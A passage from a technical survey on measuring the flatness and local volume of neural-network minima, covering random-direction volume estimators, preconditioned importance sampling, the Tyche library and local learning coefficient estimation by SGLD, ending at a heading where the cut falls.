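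The last layer computes a score for each class, and the probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores. Adding the same vector to every class's weights changes all the scores by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. Suppose there are two classes with weights 1 and −1, and the layer's input is 1. Both the bound and the exact relative flatness are then 0.42. Adding 10 to each weight leaves the exact value at 0.42 but raises the bound to 42.4.

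Opazo examines two uses of the bound. In one, Walter and colleagues (2026) turned it into a guarantee of how far an input can change before the loss rises by a given amount. The guarantee fails because it assumes that the gradient is zero for each training example, whereas at a minimum only the average gradient has to be zero. In Opazo's counterexample, three training examples have the same input, 1, but two belong to one class and the third to another. The network minimises its average loss by giving the first class a probability of 2/3. Moving the input to 0.99 then raises the loss on an example of that class by more than 210 times what the guarantee allows.

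The other use is in training. Han and colleagues trained networks with an extra term that favours a high value of the bound, and found that these networks generalised later. They see this as evidence that flatness may be necessary for generalisation. To test whether such a term acts on the function, Opazo compared 45 pairs of networks. The two networks in each pair made the same predictions, but the bound was 100 times larger for one than for the other. After one training step with the extra term, the two networks' predictions differed in every pair. In five image classifiers, some predicted probabilities differed by 0.99 or more.

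These shifts were deliberately large. In image classifiers that Opazo trained normally, the bound was at first only 10 to 12% higher than it had to be, and weight decay reduced the excess. But fixing one class's weights at zero, a standard convention, doubles the bound on average. Opazo corrects this by subtracting the average across classes from each class's weights before computing the bound. The paired networks then stayed in agreement almost to numerical precision. In networks trained on modular addition, the corrected bound was still more than 100 times the exact relative flatness. The experiments also do not establish whether flatness is necessary for generalisation.

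The corrected bound, like relative flatness, also changes with the network's confidence, a point that *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) makes about Han and colleagues' measure. Multiplying the last layer by a positive constant can therefore change the measure without changing which class the network ranks first.

### Invariance to any change of coordinates

Rescaling is only one way to describe the same network with different parameters. Dinh and colleagues point out that one-to-one changes of coordinates leave its function unchanged but can make a sharp minimum flat or a flat one sharp. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes a measure, based on the entropy of the Hessian, that is invariant to rescaling layers but not to non-linear changes of coordinates. It adds that measures with the same invariance can still differ in how closely they track generalisation.

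A more general fix is to measure the length of a step by how much it changes the network's outputs. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) does this by using the Fisher information matrix to define distance, which makes sharpness independent of the choice of coordinates. But to the extent that the Fisher matrix agrees with the Hessian of the loss, the curvature measured this way is close to 1 in every direction that affects the outputs, so sharpness differs little between minima.

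Local volume under the initialisation measure is partly invariant to changes of coordinates. If the initial distribution is transformed along with the coordinates, every set of networks keeps its probability. However, a nonlinear change of coordinates can bend the straight lines that define the star domain, which can change the networks it contains.

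## Estimating the volume from random directions

Huang and colleagues estimated volumes without the Hessian, using only the distances they measured in random directions. For ordinary volume, their method has five steps:

1. Draw a random direction u by picking N independent numbers from a normal distribution and dividing the list by its length.
2. Find the radius r(u), the distance from the anchor at which the cost first reaches the cutoff.
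3. Raise the radius to the power N.
4. Repeat this for k directions and average the results.
5. Multiply the average by ω, the volume of a ball of radius 1 in N dimensions.

Scherlis and Belrose find the radius by binary search. They start with one distance inside the region and one outside, test the midpoint, and keep the half that contains the boundary. Ten halvings narrow the interval about a thousandfold. Each test evaluates the cost on the whole set of inputs, and these evaluations take up nearly all the computation. One of Fan and colleagues' measurements took 50,000 passes over the dataset, 100 for each of 500 directions. Binary search can go wrong if the cost rises above the cutoff and then falls back below it, because a midpoint beyond the first crossing may appear to be inside the region.

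The method's formula is easiest to see in two dimensions. Lines from the anchor cut the region into thin slices, like a pie. A slice with radius r and small angle dφ has area ½r²dφ, so the whole area is π times the average of r² over all directions. For an ellipse with half-lengths 1 and 10, r² averages 10 and the area is 10π.

In N dimensions each slice is a narrow cone. Its cross-section at distance t from the anchor is proportional to tᴺ⁻¹, so its volume is proportional to the integral of tᴺ⁻¹ from 0 to r, which is rᴺ/N. Adding up the cones gives

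volume = (A/N) × average of r(u)ᴺ = ω × average of r(u)ᴺ,

where A is the surface area of the unit ball. The formula is exact for any star domain with finite volume, because each line from the anchor leaves such a region only once. The factor ω is extremely small in high dimensions (about 10⁻⁸⁸⁶ for N = 1,000), but it is the same for all networks with equally many weights and cancels when their volumes are compared. In the examples below, volumes are therefore in unit balls, which leaves only the average of rᴺ.

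### Why a typical direction gives too small a volume

The average is exact over all possible directions, but a sample of a few hundred can miss it by a huge factor. Take an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions with 500 half-lengths of 1 and 500 of 10. Its volume is the product of the half-lengths, 10⁵⁰⁰ unit balls. If R₁, R₂ and so on are the half-lengths, the radius in direction u satisfies

1/r² = u₁²/R₁² + u₂²/R₂² + …

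The squared components of u add up to 1, and in a random direction about half of that total falls on the short axes and half on the long ones. So 1/r² is about 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505, and r is about 1.41. This makes r¹⁰⁰⁰ only about 10¹⁴⁸, which is 352 orders of magnitude too small.

The table shows that using more random directions improves the estimate very little. Its second column gives the part of the direction's squared length that lies along the short axes.

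| Direction | Share on short axes | Radius | Volume it gives | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 50% | 1.41 | 10¹⁴⁸ | most draws |
| Best of 100 | 45% | 1.49 | 10¹⁷³ | 1 in 100 |
| Best of a million | 39% | 1.58 | 10²⁰⁰ | 1 in a million |
| Gives the true volume | 9% | 3.16 | 10⁵⁰⁰ | 1 in 10¹²² |
| Contributes most to the average | 1% | 7.11 | 10⁸⁵² | 1 in 10³⁵² |

The directions in the last row are so rare that no sample will include one, but they make the exact average 10⁵⁰⁰. Every sampled value is therefore below that average.

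Scherlis and Belrose express the error in terms of two means. In a typical direction, r² is close to the harmonic mean of the squared half-lengths, which is the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals. Here it is 1/0.505 = 1.98. The volume depends on the geometric mean of the squared half-lengths, the N-th root of their product, which is 10 here. The harmonic mean is never larger than the geometric mean, and the two are equal only if all the half-lengths are equal. Raising both means to the power N/2 makes even a small difference between them enormous.

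Because 1/R² is proportional to the curvature in each direction, its average over random directions is proportional to the trace of the Hessian. The radius in a typical direction therefore depends on the trace, whereas the volume depends on the determinant. Suppose one region in 3,000 dimensions has a curvature of 100 along 1,000 axes, 1 along another 1,000 and 0.01 along the rest, while a second region has a curvature of 1 in every direction. The volumes are equal, but the method would typically estimate the first to be smaller by about 2,290 orders of magnitude.

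Underestimation affects comparisons between networks as well as absolute volumes. Huang and colleagues used 3,000 directions for each minimum, far too few to include the rare long directions, so they underestimated the volumes of both good and bad minima. The true gap between the volumes could be larger or smaller than the one they found, depending on how much each estimate falls short.

### A lower bound on the logarithm

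The volumes are too large or too small for ordinary double-precision arithmetic, which stops at about 10³⁰⁸, so researchers work with the logarithm of the estimate. By Jensen's inequality, if an estimate varies but is right on average, its logarithm is too low on average. The difference is called the Jensen gap. For example, if an estimate is equally likely to be 10² or 10⁶, its average is about 10^5.7, but its base-10 logarithm averages only 4, so the gap is about 1.7.

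If the natural logarithm of the estimate has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the gap is σ²/2. For a single direction in the ellipsoid example, this formula gives about 104 orders of magnitude. The actual gap is about 351 orders of magnitude, because very large estimates are more common than they would be if the logarithm were normally distributed, though still far too rare to appear in a sample.

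A large overestimate is very unlikely. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity is at least c times its average with probability at most 1/c. The estimate is never negative and its average is the true volume, so the chance of overestimating by m or more orders of magnitude is at most 1 in 10ᵐ. An overestimate by 100 orders of magnitude would hardly matter for a network with millions of weights, and its probability is at most 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Scherlis and Belrose therefore treat the result as a lower bound on the local volume.

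The inequality covers only errors from the random choice of directions. For example, if binary search misses the first crossing, the measured radius is too long and the volume estimate can be too high.

In a large network, the average also depends almost entirely on the longest radius in the sample. With N = 31 million weights, lengthening a radius r by one part in a million multiplies rᴺ by about 10¹³. Scherlis and Belrose found that even in their 4,810-weight digit network, the estimate nearly equalled the largest sample on a logarithmic scale. Fan and colleagues' volume estimates grow with the number of directions for the same reason, since each new direction may have the longest radius so far.

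### How widely the samples vary

The spread of the samples may not be a reliable guide to the size of the error. For an ellipsoid, one can derive the spread directly. Let λᵢ = 1/Rᵢ² be the curvature along axis i, and let q = λ₁u₁² + λ₂u₂² + … . Then r² = 1/q, so ln(rᴺ) = −(N/2) ln q.

For a random direction, uᵢ² averages 1/N, so q averages the mean curvature m. The average of uᵢ⁴ is 3/(N(N + 2)), and the average of uᵢ²uⱼ² for two different axes is 1/(N(N + 2)). Adding up these terms gives q a variance of 2s²/(N + 2), where s² is the variance of the curvatures. When q stays close to m, the variance of ln q is approximately the variance of q divided by m². Multiplying by (N/2)² gives

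variance of ln rᴺ ≈ N²/(2(N + 2)) × (s/m)².

The ratio s/m is the coefficient of variation of the curvatures. In the worked ellipsoid its square is 0.96, so the variance is 479 and the standard deviation is 22, or 9.5 orders of magnitude. The formula in Scherlis and Belrose's appendix has N³ in place of N², which would make the standard deviation about 300 orders of magnitude. They conclude from that formula that the variance is generally of order N², but without the extra factor of N it is of order N unless s/m grows with N.

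The correction makes the spread of the samples a less reliable measure of the error. If the ellipsoid in the worked example had more dimensions, with half its axes still short and half long, the shortfall would grow in proportion to the number of dimensions N, but the standard deviation would grow only in proportion to √N. With 1,000 dimensions the true logarithm is 37 standard deviations above a typical sample, and with a million it is about 1,200. A histogram of the samples would show a narrow peak, but not that the peak is far below the true value.

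Scherlis and Belrose also report that the standard deviation in their experiments is of order N. This is consistent with the corrected formula if a few very steep directions dominate the mean curvature. Suppose 10 of 1,000 curvatures are 10,000 and the rest are 1. The true volume is 10⁻²⁰ times that of the unit ball, the estimate from a typical direction is about 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ times, and the standard deviation is almost 100 orders of magnitude. If N grows while the same ten directions dominate, (s/m)² grows roughly in proportion to N, and so does the standard deviation. The underestimate is also larger than in the first example, which is consistent with their remark that outlying axes make the underestimation worse.

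### Favouring the long directions

Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by making long directions more likely and then correcting for having done so, a technique called importance sampling. They multiply each random direction u by a matrix P, the preconditioner, to get a vector v = Pu. They then measure the radius along v̂, which is v shortened or lengthened to length 1. The estimate becomes

volume ≈ ω × average of (r(v̂)/|v|)ᴺ,

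where |v| is the length of v.

The correction |v| comes from a change of coordinates. Writing each displacement from the anchor as P times a new vector z gives the region a different shape in the z coordinates. Moving a distance t along u in these coordinates means moving a distance t|v| along v̂ in weight space, so the radius in the new coordinates is r(v̂)/|v|. The formula is the original method applied to the reshaped region. The determinant of P must be 1 so that the change of coordinates preserves volume.

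For the worked ellipsoid, the best P stretches each axis in proportion to its half-length. Dividing the half-lengths 1 and 10 by their geometric mean, √10, gives factors of 0.316 and 3.16. Each factor applies to 500 axes, so the product of all 1,000 factors is 1, as required. In the new coordinates every half-length is 3.16, so the ellipsoid is a ball.

A typical u then gives a v of length 2.25, with only about 1% of its squared length on the short axes. These are the directions in the last row of the table, which ordinary sampling would produce once in 10³⁵² draws. The radius along v̂ is 7.11, so the ratio r(v̂)/|v| is 7.11/2.25 = 3.16, and its thousandth power is 10⁵⁰⁰. The values of |v| and r(v̂) vary between directions, but their ratio is always 3.16, so a single direction gives the exact volume.

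A badly chosen P makes the estimate less accurate. If the region were already a ball, the same P would turn it into an ellipsoid, and the typical estimate would be too low by 352 orders of magnitude. However, Markov's inequality applies to every preconditioner with determinant 1, so each gives a lower bound on the same volume. The highest estimate is therefore almost certainly the most accurate, and one can choose between preconditioners without knowing the true volume.

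For a quadratic cost, the ideal P is proportional to H^(−1/2). It has the same eigenvectors as the Hessian H, and its eigenvalues are proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue of H. This is infinite when λ is zero, and in practice λ can also be negative, so Scherlis and Belrose use 1/(√|λ| + δ) instead. The small constant δ limits how far P can stretch a flat direction. They then rescale P so that its determinant is 1.

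The full Hessian is practical only for very small networks, so they also tried using only its diagonal, which gives P one stretching factor for each weight. Computing the diagonal exactly takes as much work as computing the full matrix, but a method called HesScale approximates it efficiently. For larger networks, they estimated the diagonal using numbers that the Adam optimiser had already computed. Adam, a common variant of SGD, keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient (the second moment), and they used this average as the estimate.

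A diagonal preconditioner cannot correct for an ellipsoid that lies at an angle to the weight axes. Suppose two weights have a curvature of 100 when they move together and 1 when they move in opposite directions. Both diagonal entries of the Hessian are then 50.5, so the preconditioner scales the two weights equally and leaves the ellipsoid's shape unchanged. The full Hessian would show that the ellipsoid is longer in the direction where the weights move oppositely.

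### Weighting by the initialisation measure

The method so far estimates ordinary volume, which is infinite if some weights have no effect. The estimate is still finite, because a random direction changes all the weights and almost never lies exactly along the axis of an unused weight, so each measured radius is finite. But the estimate keeps growing as more directions are added, without converging.

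To measure the probability of drawing a network in the region, Scherlis and Belrose replace rᴺ with an integral along each direction. One direction then contributes

A × (integral from 0 to r(v̂) of p(θ + t v̂) tᴺ⁻¹ dt) / |v|ᴺ,

where θ is the anchor and p is the probability density from which the initial weights are drawn. Their printed formula evaluates p along u, but the radius is measured along v̂, so the density has to be as well. If p were 1 everywhere, the integral would be rᴺ/N, which gives the earlier formula. With a Gaussian density it stays finite even if the radius is infinite, which is why EleutherAI also uses it. Directions that lead back towards zero, where the density is highest, count for more than directions that lead away from it.

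Computing the integral requires care because nearly all of it can come from a very narrow range of distances. Suppose the anchor is at zero, N is 10,000 and each weight has a standard deviation of 1. As the distance t increases, the factor tᴺ⁻¹ rises steeply and the density falls steeply, so their product has a peak at about 100, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. Increasing the radius from 90 to 110 therefore raises the share of the integral covered from less than 10⁻⁴⁶ to practically all of it.

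Scherlis and Belrose write the integrand as an exponential and approximate its exponent by a quadratic. The integral then becomes part of the area under a bell curve, which standard numerical routines can compute accurately. They report that the approximation introduces less error than the computer's rounding. The remaining weakness of the estimate is therefore the choice of directions.

### Which preconditioner works best

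Scherlis and Belrose compared the preconditioners on the digit network, using 3,000 random directions for each. The cost function was the KL divergence on 773 held-out images. For each preconditioner, they chose the δ that gave the highest estimate.

| Preconditioner | Best δ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | baseline |
| Full Hessian of the KL divergence | 0.1 | very close to baseline |
| Adam first moment | 0.001 | between baseline and the best group |
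| Hessian diagonal | 0.01 | much higher than baseline |
| HesScale | 0.01 | much higher than baseline |
| Adam second moment | 0.001 | much higher than baseline |

The last three gave very similar results. The poor result for the full Hessian surprised Scherlis and Belrose, since it would give the exact volume for a perfect ellipsoid. They suggest that the directions with the lowest curvature at the anchor may be slightly misaligned with the longest directions of the region, so the full Hessian could be fitting the centre of the region too closely. But they point out that this does not explain why restricting the preconditioner to the weight axes helps so much.

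Adam's second moment needs the least computation of the good options and works about as well as the exact diagonal, so Scherlis and Belrose used it for their larger networks. These were Pythia 31M and a small version of ConvNeXt, an image-recognition network, with 3.4 million weights. With 1,000 random directions per network, the preconditioner raised the estimates and reduced the spread of the samples in both. The new estimates were several standard deviations above most of those made without a preconditioner, so adding more random directions would probably not have achieved the same improvement.

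The normally trained ConvNeXt was an exception. One of the directions drawn without a preconditioner was so long that it determined the whole estimate and brought it almost up to the main group of preconditioned samples. Another run with the same settings could easily miss such a direction and give a much lower volume. If only one of two networks' estimates includes such a direction, the difference between the estimates is partly due to chance.

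The improvements also show that the error without a preconditioner is at least millions of orders of magnitude, according to Scherlis and Belrose. The improved estimate is still only a lower bound, so the improvements don't show how much error remains. Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the true volume.

Trends in the estimates may be more reliable than their absolute values. Scherlis and Belrose measured Pythia 31M at several stages of training, and their preconditioned estimates were modestly higher than the unpreconditioned ones throughout but changed in parallel with them. When Fan and colleagues repeated their measurements with 50 directions instead of 500, the volumes were smaller but the trends were the same. The minima they compared had clearly different radii in most tasks, but not in the spiral task, where changing the loss cutoff could change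 which minimum appeared larger.

Agreement between repeated measurements is still weaker evidence than it seems. If two networks differ in the trace of the Hessian, their typical radii will differ too, and samples of 50 and 500 directions will both show this. But if the network with smaller typical radii has larger radii in the very long directions, neither sample will reveal it, because neither includes those directions. A comparison is more convincing if it gives the same result with and without a good preconditioner, as Scherlis and Belrose's comparison of normal and poisoned ConvNeXt networks did.

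### Numerical limits and the Tyche library

Most of Scherlis and Belrose's measurements used 100 directions. When they varied the cutoff for Pythia 31M, the estimates followed a fairly regular trend until the cutoff reached about 10 nats, where the Adam preconditioner began to fail. Raising δ partly corrected this. The preconditioner for ConvNeXt failed at a lower cutoff. A likely reason is that Adam's averages describe the cost near the anchor, while a cutoff of 10 nats allows a thousand times as much divergence as the usual 0.01. The region then extends to places where the curvature may be quite different, so stretching directions according to the curvature at the anchor can worsen the estimate. A larger δ makes the stretching less extreme.

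At a very low cutoff of 10⁻⁶ nats, the estimated volume of the poisoned ConvNeXt suddenly dropped. Scherlis and Belrose did not investigate this in detail but suspect rounding errors, which matter more as the differences between the networks' outputs shrink. Their ConvNeXt results were regular between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² nats.

EleutherAI's software library *Tyche* (2024) implements the method, with either the loss or the KL divergence as the cost function and either a uniform or a Gaussian distribution of weights. According to its documentation, the divergence at the measured edge should be within 10% of the cutoff. If the cost function is quadratic, a 10% error in the cutoff changes the radius by about 5%. For a network with 31 million weights, a 5% change in every direction would change the volume by about 640,000 orders of magnitude. That is less than 0.2% of the 360 million orders of magnitude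 in the estimate for Pythia 31M, but it could matter when comparing two networks whose volumes are close.

The library gives natural logarithms, whereas Scherlis and Belrose's paper gives powers of ten. On the library's scale, the estimate for Pythia 31M is about −830 million. As of April 2025, the library's general interface for language models did not support preconditioners. Anyone using it for a new model would therefore get the original method, with its larger error, unless they adapted the separate code for the paper's own networks.

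EleutherAI describes Tyche as very fast but warns that it can dramatically underestimate a region's volume. At the time, EleutherAI was also developing Palamedes, a slower package meant to estimate volumes much more precisely by exploring the region with noisy gradient steps instead of straight lines.

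## How the volume shrinks with the cutoff

Lowering the cutoff ε shrinks the region around a trained network, but not at the same rate for every network. Let V(ε) be the volume of all weight settings near a minimum whose loss exceeds the minimum's by less than ε. For small ε, it roughly follows a power law,

V(ε) ≈ C·ε^λ,

where C and λ depend on the minimum but not on ε. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, call the exponent λ the local learning coefficient, or LLC. On a plot of log V against log ε, λ is the slope and log C sets the height of the line. Halving the cutoff divides the volume by 2^λ, so it takes λ more bits to specify the smaller region. At some minima the formula has an extra factor, a power of ln(1/ε). Lau and colleagues count all such points in a small ball around the minimum, including those that a star domain would miss.

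If the loss curves upwards in all N directions, the quadratic formula for the volume applies. The cutoff appears in this formula only as ε^(N/2), so λ is N/2 and the curvatures affect only C. Neural network minima usually have directions in which the loss rises more slowly than quadratically or not at all, which makes λ smaller.

### Exponents that the Hessian cannot give

For a single weight x with loss x², the region runs from −√ε to √ε. Its length is 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. With loss x⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.

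A network that multiplies its input by two weights, x and y, in turn has the loss x²y² if the target is 0 instead of 1. The loss is below ε in a cross-shaped region whose arms lie along the axes and get thinner away from the centre. Inside the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, a quarter of the cross has area √ε plus the integral of √ε/x from √ε to 1. The whole area is therefore √ε·(4 + 2 ln(1/ε)). The exponent of ε is 1/2, as for the loss x², but the logarithm makes the area shrink more slowly as ε decreases.

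| Loss | V(ε) | At ε = 10⁻⁴ | At ε = 10⁻⁸ | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 2ε^(1/2) | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 1/2 |
| x⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1/4 |
| x²y² | ε^(1/2)·(4 + 2 ln(1/ε)) | 0.22 | 0.0041 | 1/2, with a logarithm |

At zero, the second derivative of x⁴ and every entry of the Hessian of x²y² are zero, so the quadratic formula gives an infinite volume for both. It also gives an infinite volume for x⁶ and x⁴y⁴, even though x⁶ has a different exponent (1/6) from x⁴, and x⁴y⁴ has a different exponent (1/4) from x²y².

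Zero eigenvalues do not always cause this problem. Near the point (1, 0), the loss x²y² behaves like y², so half the number of non-zero eigenvalues gives the right exponent, 1/2. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) proves a general version for the KL divergence from a trained network. If the matrix of first derivatives of the network's predictions has the same rank everywhere near the anchor, λ is half that rank. The rule fails at the centre of the cross because the rank is 0 there but 1 elsewhere on the arms.

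The general rule comes from singular learning theory, which Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. The theory uses new coordinates u₁, u₂, and so on, chosen so that the loss is a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁)·u₂^(2k₂)·…, and the change of coordinates multiplies small volumes by u₁^(h₁)·u₂^(h₂)·…, up to a smooth positive factor. Each coordinate uᵢ that appears in the loss gives a number (hᵢ + 1)/(2kᵢ). The smallest of these numbers is λ, and a tie for the smallest adds a logarithmic factor to the volume.

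For x²y², both coordinates give 1/2, and this tie produces the logarithm. For x²y⁴, they give 1/2 and 1/4, so λ is the smaller value, 1/4, and there is no logarithm. Polar coordinates turn the loss x² + y² into r², which has the required product form, and the area element gains a factor of r. So h and k are both 1 and λ = 1, which agrees with the region's area, πε.

Finding such coordinates is intractable for most networks (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025, *From Global to Local*). Exact exponents are available for deep linear networks, which have layers but no ReLUs or similar functions. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) also gives an algorithm for computing the exact exponent for any polynomial in two variables.

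One advantage of the exponent λ over the volume itself is that rescaling the weights does not change it. Near a minimum, a smooth, invertible change of coordinates multiplies volumes by a factor that stays between two fixed positive numbers. Lau and colleagues use this to prove that such a change can alter C but not λ. The large changes in volume that rescaling causes are therefore changes in C.

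### Why more data favours a lower exponent

Singular learning theory describes Bayesian learning, which produces a probability distribution over all weight settings instead of a single trained network. After n training examples, this distribution, the posterior, gives each setting a probability proportional to its prior probability times e^(−n × loss). As n grows, the posterior tolerates less excess loss, on average about λ/n near a minimum. The total weight it gives to the neighbourhood of a minimum with loss L is proportional to

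e^(−nL) · C · n^(−λ),

up to a factor that does not depend on n. The negative logarithm of this total is the free energy:

free energy ≈ nL + λ ln n + terms that do not grow with n.

One of the remaining terms is −ln C. If the volume has a logarithmic factor, there is also a term that grows like ln ln n. The region with the lower free energy has the higher posterior probability.

Suppose two solutions have the same loss, but the first has exponent λ = 10 and the second has λ = 12. With 50,000 examples, the second has a free energy higher by 2 ln 50,000 = 21.6, so the first is about 2.5 billion times more probable under the posterior, ignoring constant terms. If the second solution's loss is instead lower by 0.001, its loss term is lower by 50, which outweighs the 21.6 and makes the second more probable. With only 10,000 examples, the same difference in loss would contribute 10 and the difference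 in exponents 18.4, so the first would be more probable. With enough data, the posterior favours the solution with lower loss and, among solutions with equal loss, the one with the lower exponent.

The theorem does not cover SGD. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, note that the idea that SGD finds the solutions the posterior favours has some support but remains a hypothesis. They tested it on small transformers that learned to classify sequences of brackets. A network could fit the training data perfectly either by checking that the brackets nest correctly or by checking only for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Wang and Murfet calculated how much each training example affected the LLC of each solution, then reweighted the data to raise the LLC of the one they didn't want. The share of networks that learned each rule shifted in the predicted direction. But reweighting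 also changes the gradients that SGD follows, so the shift need not have come from the exponents.

A function can have a low exponent without being simple in any general sense. Lau and colleagues give the example of a model with one weight w that outputs w⁸ times a simple function plus (1 − w⁸) times a random lookup table. The simple function, at w = 1, has λ = 1/2, and the lookup table, at w = 0, has λ = 1/16. The posterior therefore favours the lookup table when both fit the data. The weights play a different role in an ordinary network, and Lau and colleagues consider it possible that its exponents reflect simplicity in a sense that extends beyond the particular architecture.

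### Estimating the exponent by Langevin sampling

The random-direction method measures V(ε) at one cutoff. Lau and colleagues estimate λ directly, from the average loss of random weight settings near the anchor w*:

1. Choose an inverse temperature β = 1/ln n, which makes the posterior broader than it would be at β = 1.
2. Define a probability distribution over weights w, proportional to exp(−nβ × loss − (γ/2)·|w − w*|²). The second term ties the samples to the anchor, and a larger γ ties them more tightly.
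3. Starting from the anchor, repeatedly take a small step down the gradient of the loss on a random batch, with a pull back towards the anchor, and add Gaussian noise. This is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD).
4. Discard the early steps, when the loss is still rising, and average the loss over the rest.
5. Subtract the loss at the anchor and multiply the difference by nβ.

With 50,000 training examples, nβ is about 4,620. An average loss 0.1 above the anchor's would therefore give an estimate of 462.

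Multiplying by nβ gives λ because the average excess loss near a minimum is λ/(nβ). For the loss x², the distribution in step 2 (without the γ term) is a bell curve with variance 1/(2nβ). The average loss is also 1/(2nβ), so the estimate is 1/2. For 100x², the bell curve is ten times narrower but the average loss is the same, so the estimate is again 1/2 and does not depend on the constant C.

With the γ term, the estimate depends on curvature again. In a quadratic region, a direction with curvature μ contributes

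½ · nβμ/(nβμ + γ).

Ji and colleagues describe an equivalent sum as a soft count of the directions that the data constrain. With nβ = 4,620 and γ = 1, a curvature of 0.1 contributes almost exactly 1/2, a curvature of 0.0002 about 1/4, and a curvature of one millionth 0.002. When the curvatures are very low, each contribution is proportional to its curvature, so the estimate behaves like the trace of the Hessian.

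### Learning rate, batch size and momentum

Lau and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout the training of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. In separate experiments, they varied the learning rate (the size of SGD's steps) from 0.005 to 0.2, the batch size from 16 to 1,024, and the momentum (how much of each step carries over into the next) from 0 to 0.9. They trained five networks at each setting.

Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy. The training loss reached zero in most cases, so it could not have shown these differences. Stronger penalties on large weights also lowered the estimates. These results fit the flat-minimum claim, but they do not establish that the lower LLC caused the better accuracy, because each setting also changes many other properties of the network.

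Lau and colleagues kept the sampler's settings the same within each experiment so that they could compare estimates. They could not check the absolute values, since nobody knows the true LLC of ResNet18. They removed occasional negative or divergent estimates by hand.

The chains were also too short to fully explore directions with low curvature. In the learning-rate experiment, each chain ran for 3,000 steps with a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁷. In a quadratic region with exact gradients, a direction with a curvature of 0.01 would reach only about 3% of its final variance in that many steps. The estimates therefore probably reflect the steeper directions much more than the full count.

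### How reliable the estimates are

Deep linear networks can be used to test estimates of the exponent because their true exponents are known. Lau and colleagues' estimates were close to the true values for networks with up to 100 million weights. Hitchcock and Hoogland extended this test to five samplers and to minima with different exponents in the same network. Plain SGLD gave accurate estimates at typical minima but consistently underestimated the exponent at minima where it was lowest. At the step sizes where its average error was near zero, a significant fraction of its runs diverged.

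Two samplers that adapt the step size to each weight, based on the RMSProp and Adam optimisers, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and ranked the networks more reliably, but they systematically overestimated the exponent at typical minima. Hitchcock and Hoogland also tried plain SGLD and the RMSProp version on a small language model, whose true LLC is unknown. When the step size was too large, the RMSProp version failed visibly, while plain SGLD could return a plausible but inaccurate number.

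No theorem explains why the samplers work as well as they do. Existing proofs that SGLD converges assume that the gradient does not grow too fast far from the minimum. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that this assumption fails for deep linear networks, where the loss is a polynomial whose degree is twice the number of layers.

Researchers therefore choose the settings partly by trial and error. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes looking for a range of step sizes over which the estimate stays level. The estimate also depends on γ, the strength of the tie to the anchor. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports that the estimate for a single trained network changed steadily with the logarithm of γ, and concludes that estimates are comparable only when made with the same sampler settings.

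In large language models, it is unclear whether the samples stay near the anchor. Ji and colleagues found that in Pythia-1B, the standard tie to the anchor lets each weight move by several times its own size, which changes the model's predictions. When they made the tie strong enough to preserve the predictions, the result reflected only the tie. They instead varied one component at a time within an explicit region where the predictions stayed the same, using the KL divergence as the loss.

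Estimates from the standard method can still be informative. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) found in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that these estimates track how far Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion weights can be compressed. But if the samples travel far from their starting point, the estimate describes a wide area of the loss landscape, and its link to the exponent at ε → 0 becomes doubtful.

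### Whether the constant matters

Which of two regions has the larger volume can depend on the cutoff. Suppose the first has volume ε^λ and the second has volume 1,000·ε^(λ+1/2). The second region's volume divided by the first's is 1,000·√ε, which is 100 at a cutoff of 0.01, 10 at 10⁻⁴ and 1 at 10⁻⁶. The second region, despite its larger exponent, is therefore larger until ε falls to 10⁻⁶.

Lau and colleagues consider the constant less important than the exponent. Scherlis and Belrose want to measure the volume itself, at any cutoff, because they compare networks that may be far apart in weight space. The disagreement came up again in an online discussion of their paper.

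The argument for the exponent was that only the number of dimensions matters in the limit. A flat disc has no volume, so any solid ball takes up more of three-dimensional space, whatever their sizes. Computers store weights with finite precision, so in practice the advantage of having more dimensions is exponential rather than infinite. The constant can therefore matter in principle, but only if it is extremely large.

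The reply was that the limit requires infinite data. In the free energy, the exponent is multiplied by ln n, which is only 10.8 for 50,000 examples and 27.6 for a trillion, so a large enough difference between the constants can outweigh a difference in the exponents. Its second objection was that a network may not have a definite number of constrained dimensions, since the eigenvalues of the Hessian tend to fall off gradually instead of dropping to zero. A 301-dimensional ball may not be bigger in any useful sense than a 300-dimensional one with a much larger radius.

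In a quadratic region with 4,000 weights, for example, the exponent is 2,000, but a measurement at a practical cutoff would give a much smaller number. Suppose there are 1,000 directions at each of the curvatures 1, 10⁻², 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶, and the region is weighted by a Gaussian centred on the anchor with standard deviation 1. The slope of log V against log ε is then about 1,000 at a cutoff of 1, 1,540 at 0.01 and 1,980 at 0.0001.

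Neither the exponent nor C has a negligible effect on the volume at the cutoffs researchers use. In a network with 3.4 million weights, lowering the exponent by 1% from N/2 increases the volume at a cutoff of 0.01 by about 34,000 orders of magnitude, if the power law holds up to a cutoff of 1. Widening the region by 1% in every direction, which changes only C, increases the volume by about 14,700 orders of magnitude. The stronger objection to C is that it depends on the scale of the weights.

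The dispute would matter less if researchers could measure the slope at every cutoff. Under the initialisation measure, the volume is 1 when the cutoff is high enough to include every network. Adding up the slopes from that cutoff down to a small ε gives the volume at ε, including the constant. Scherlis and Belrose propose a similar calculation that would combine SGLD runs at many temperatures and could show how far off their estimates are.

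### A slope of N/2 in KL regions

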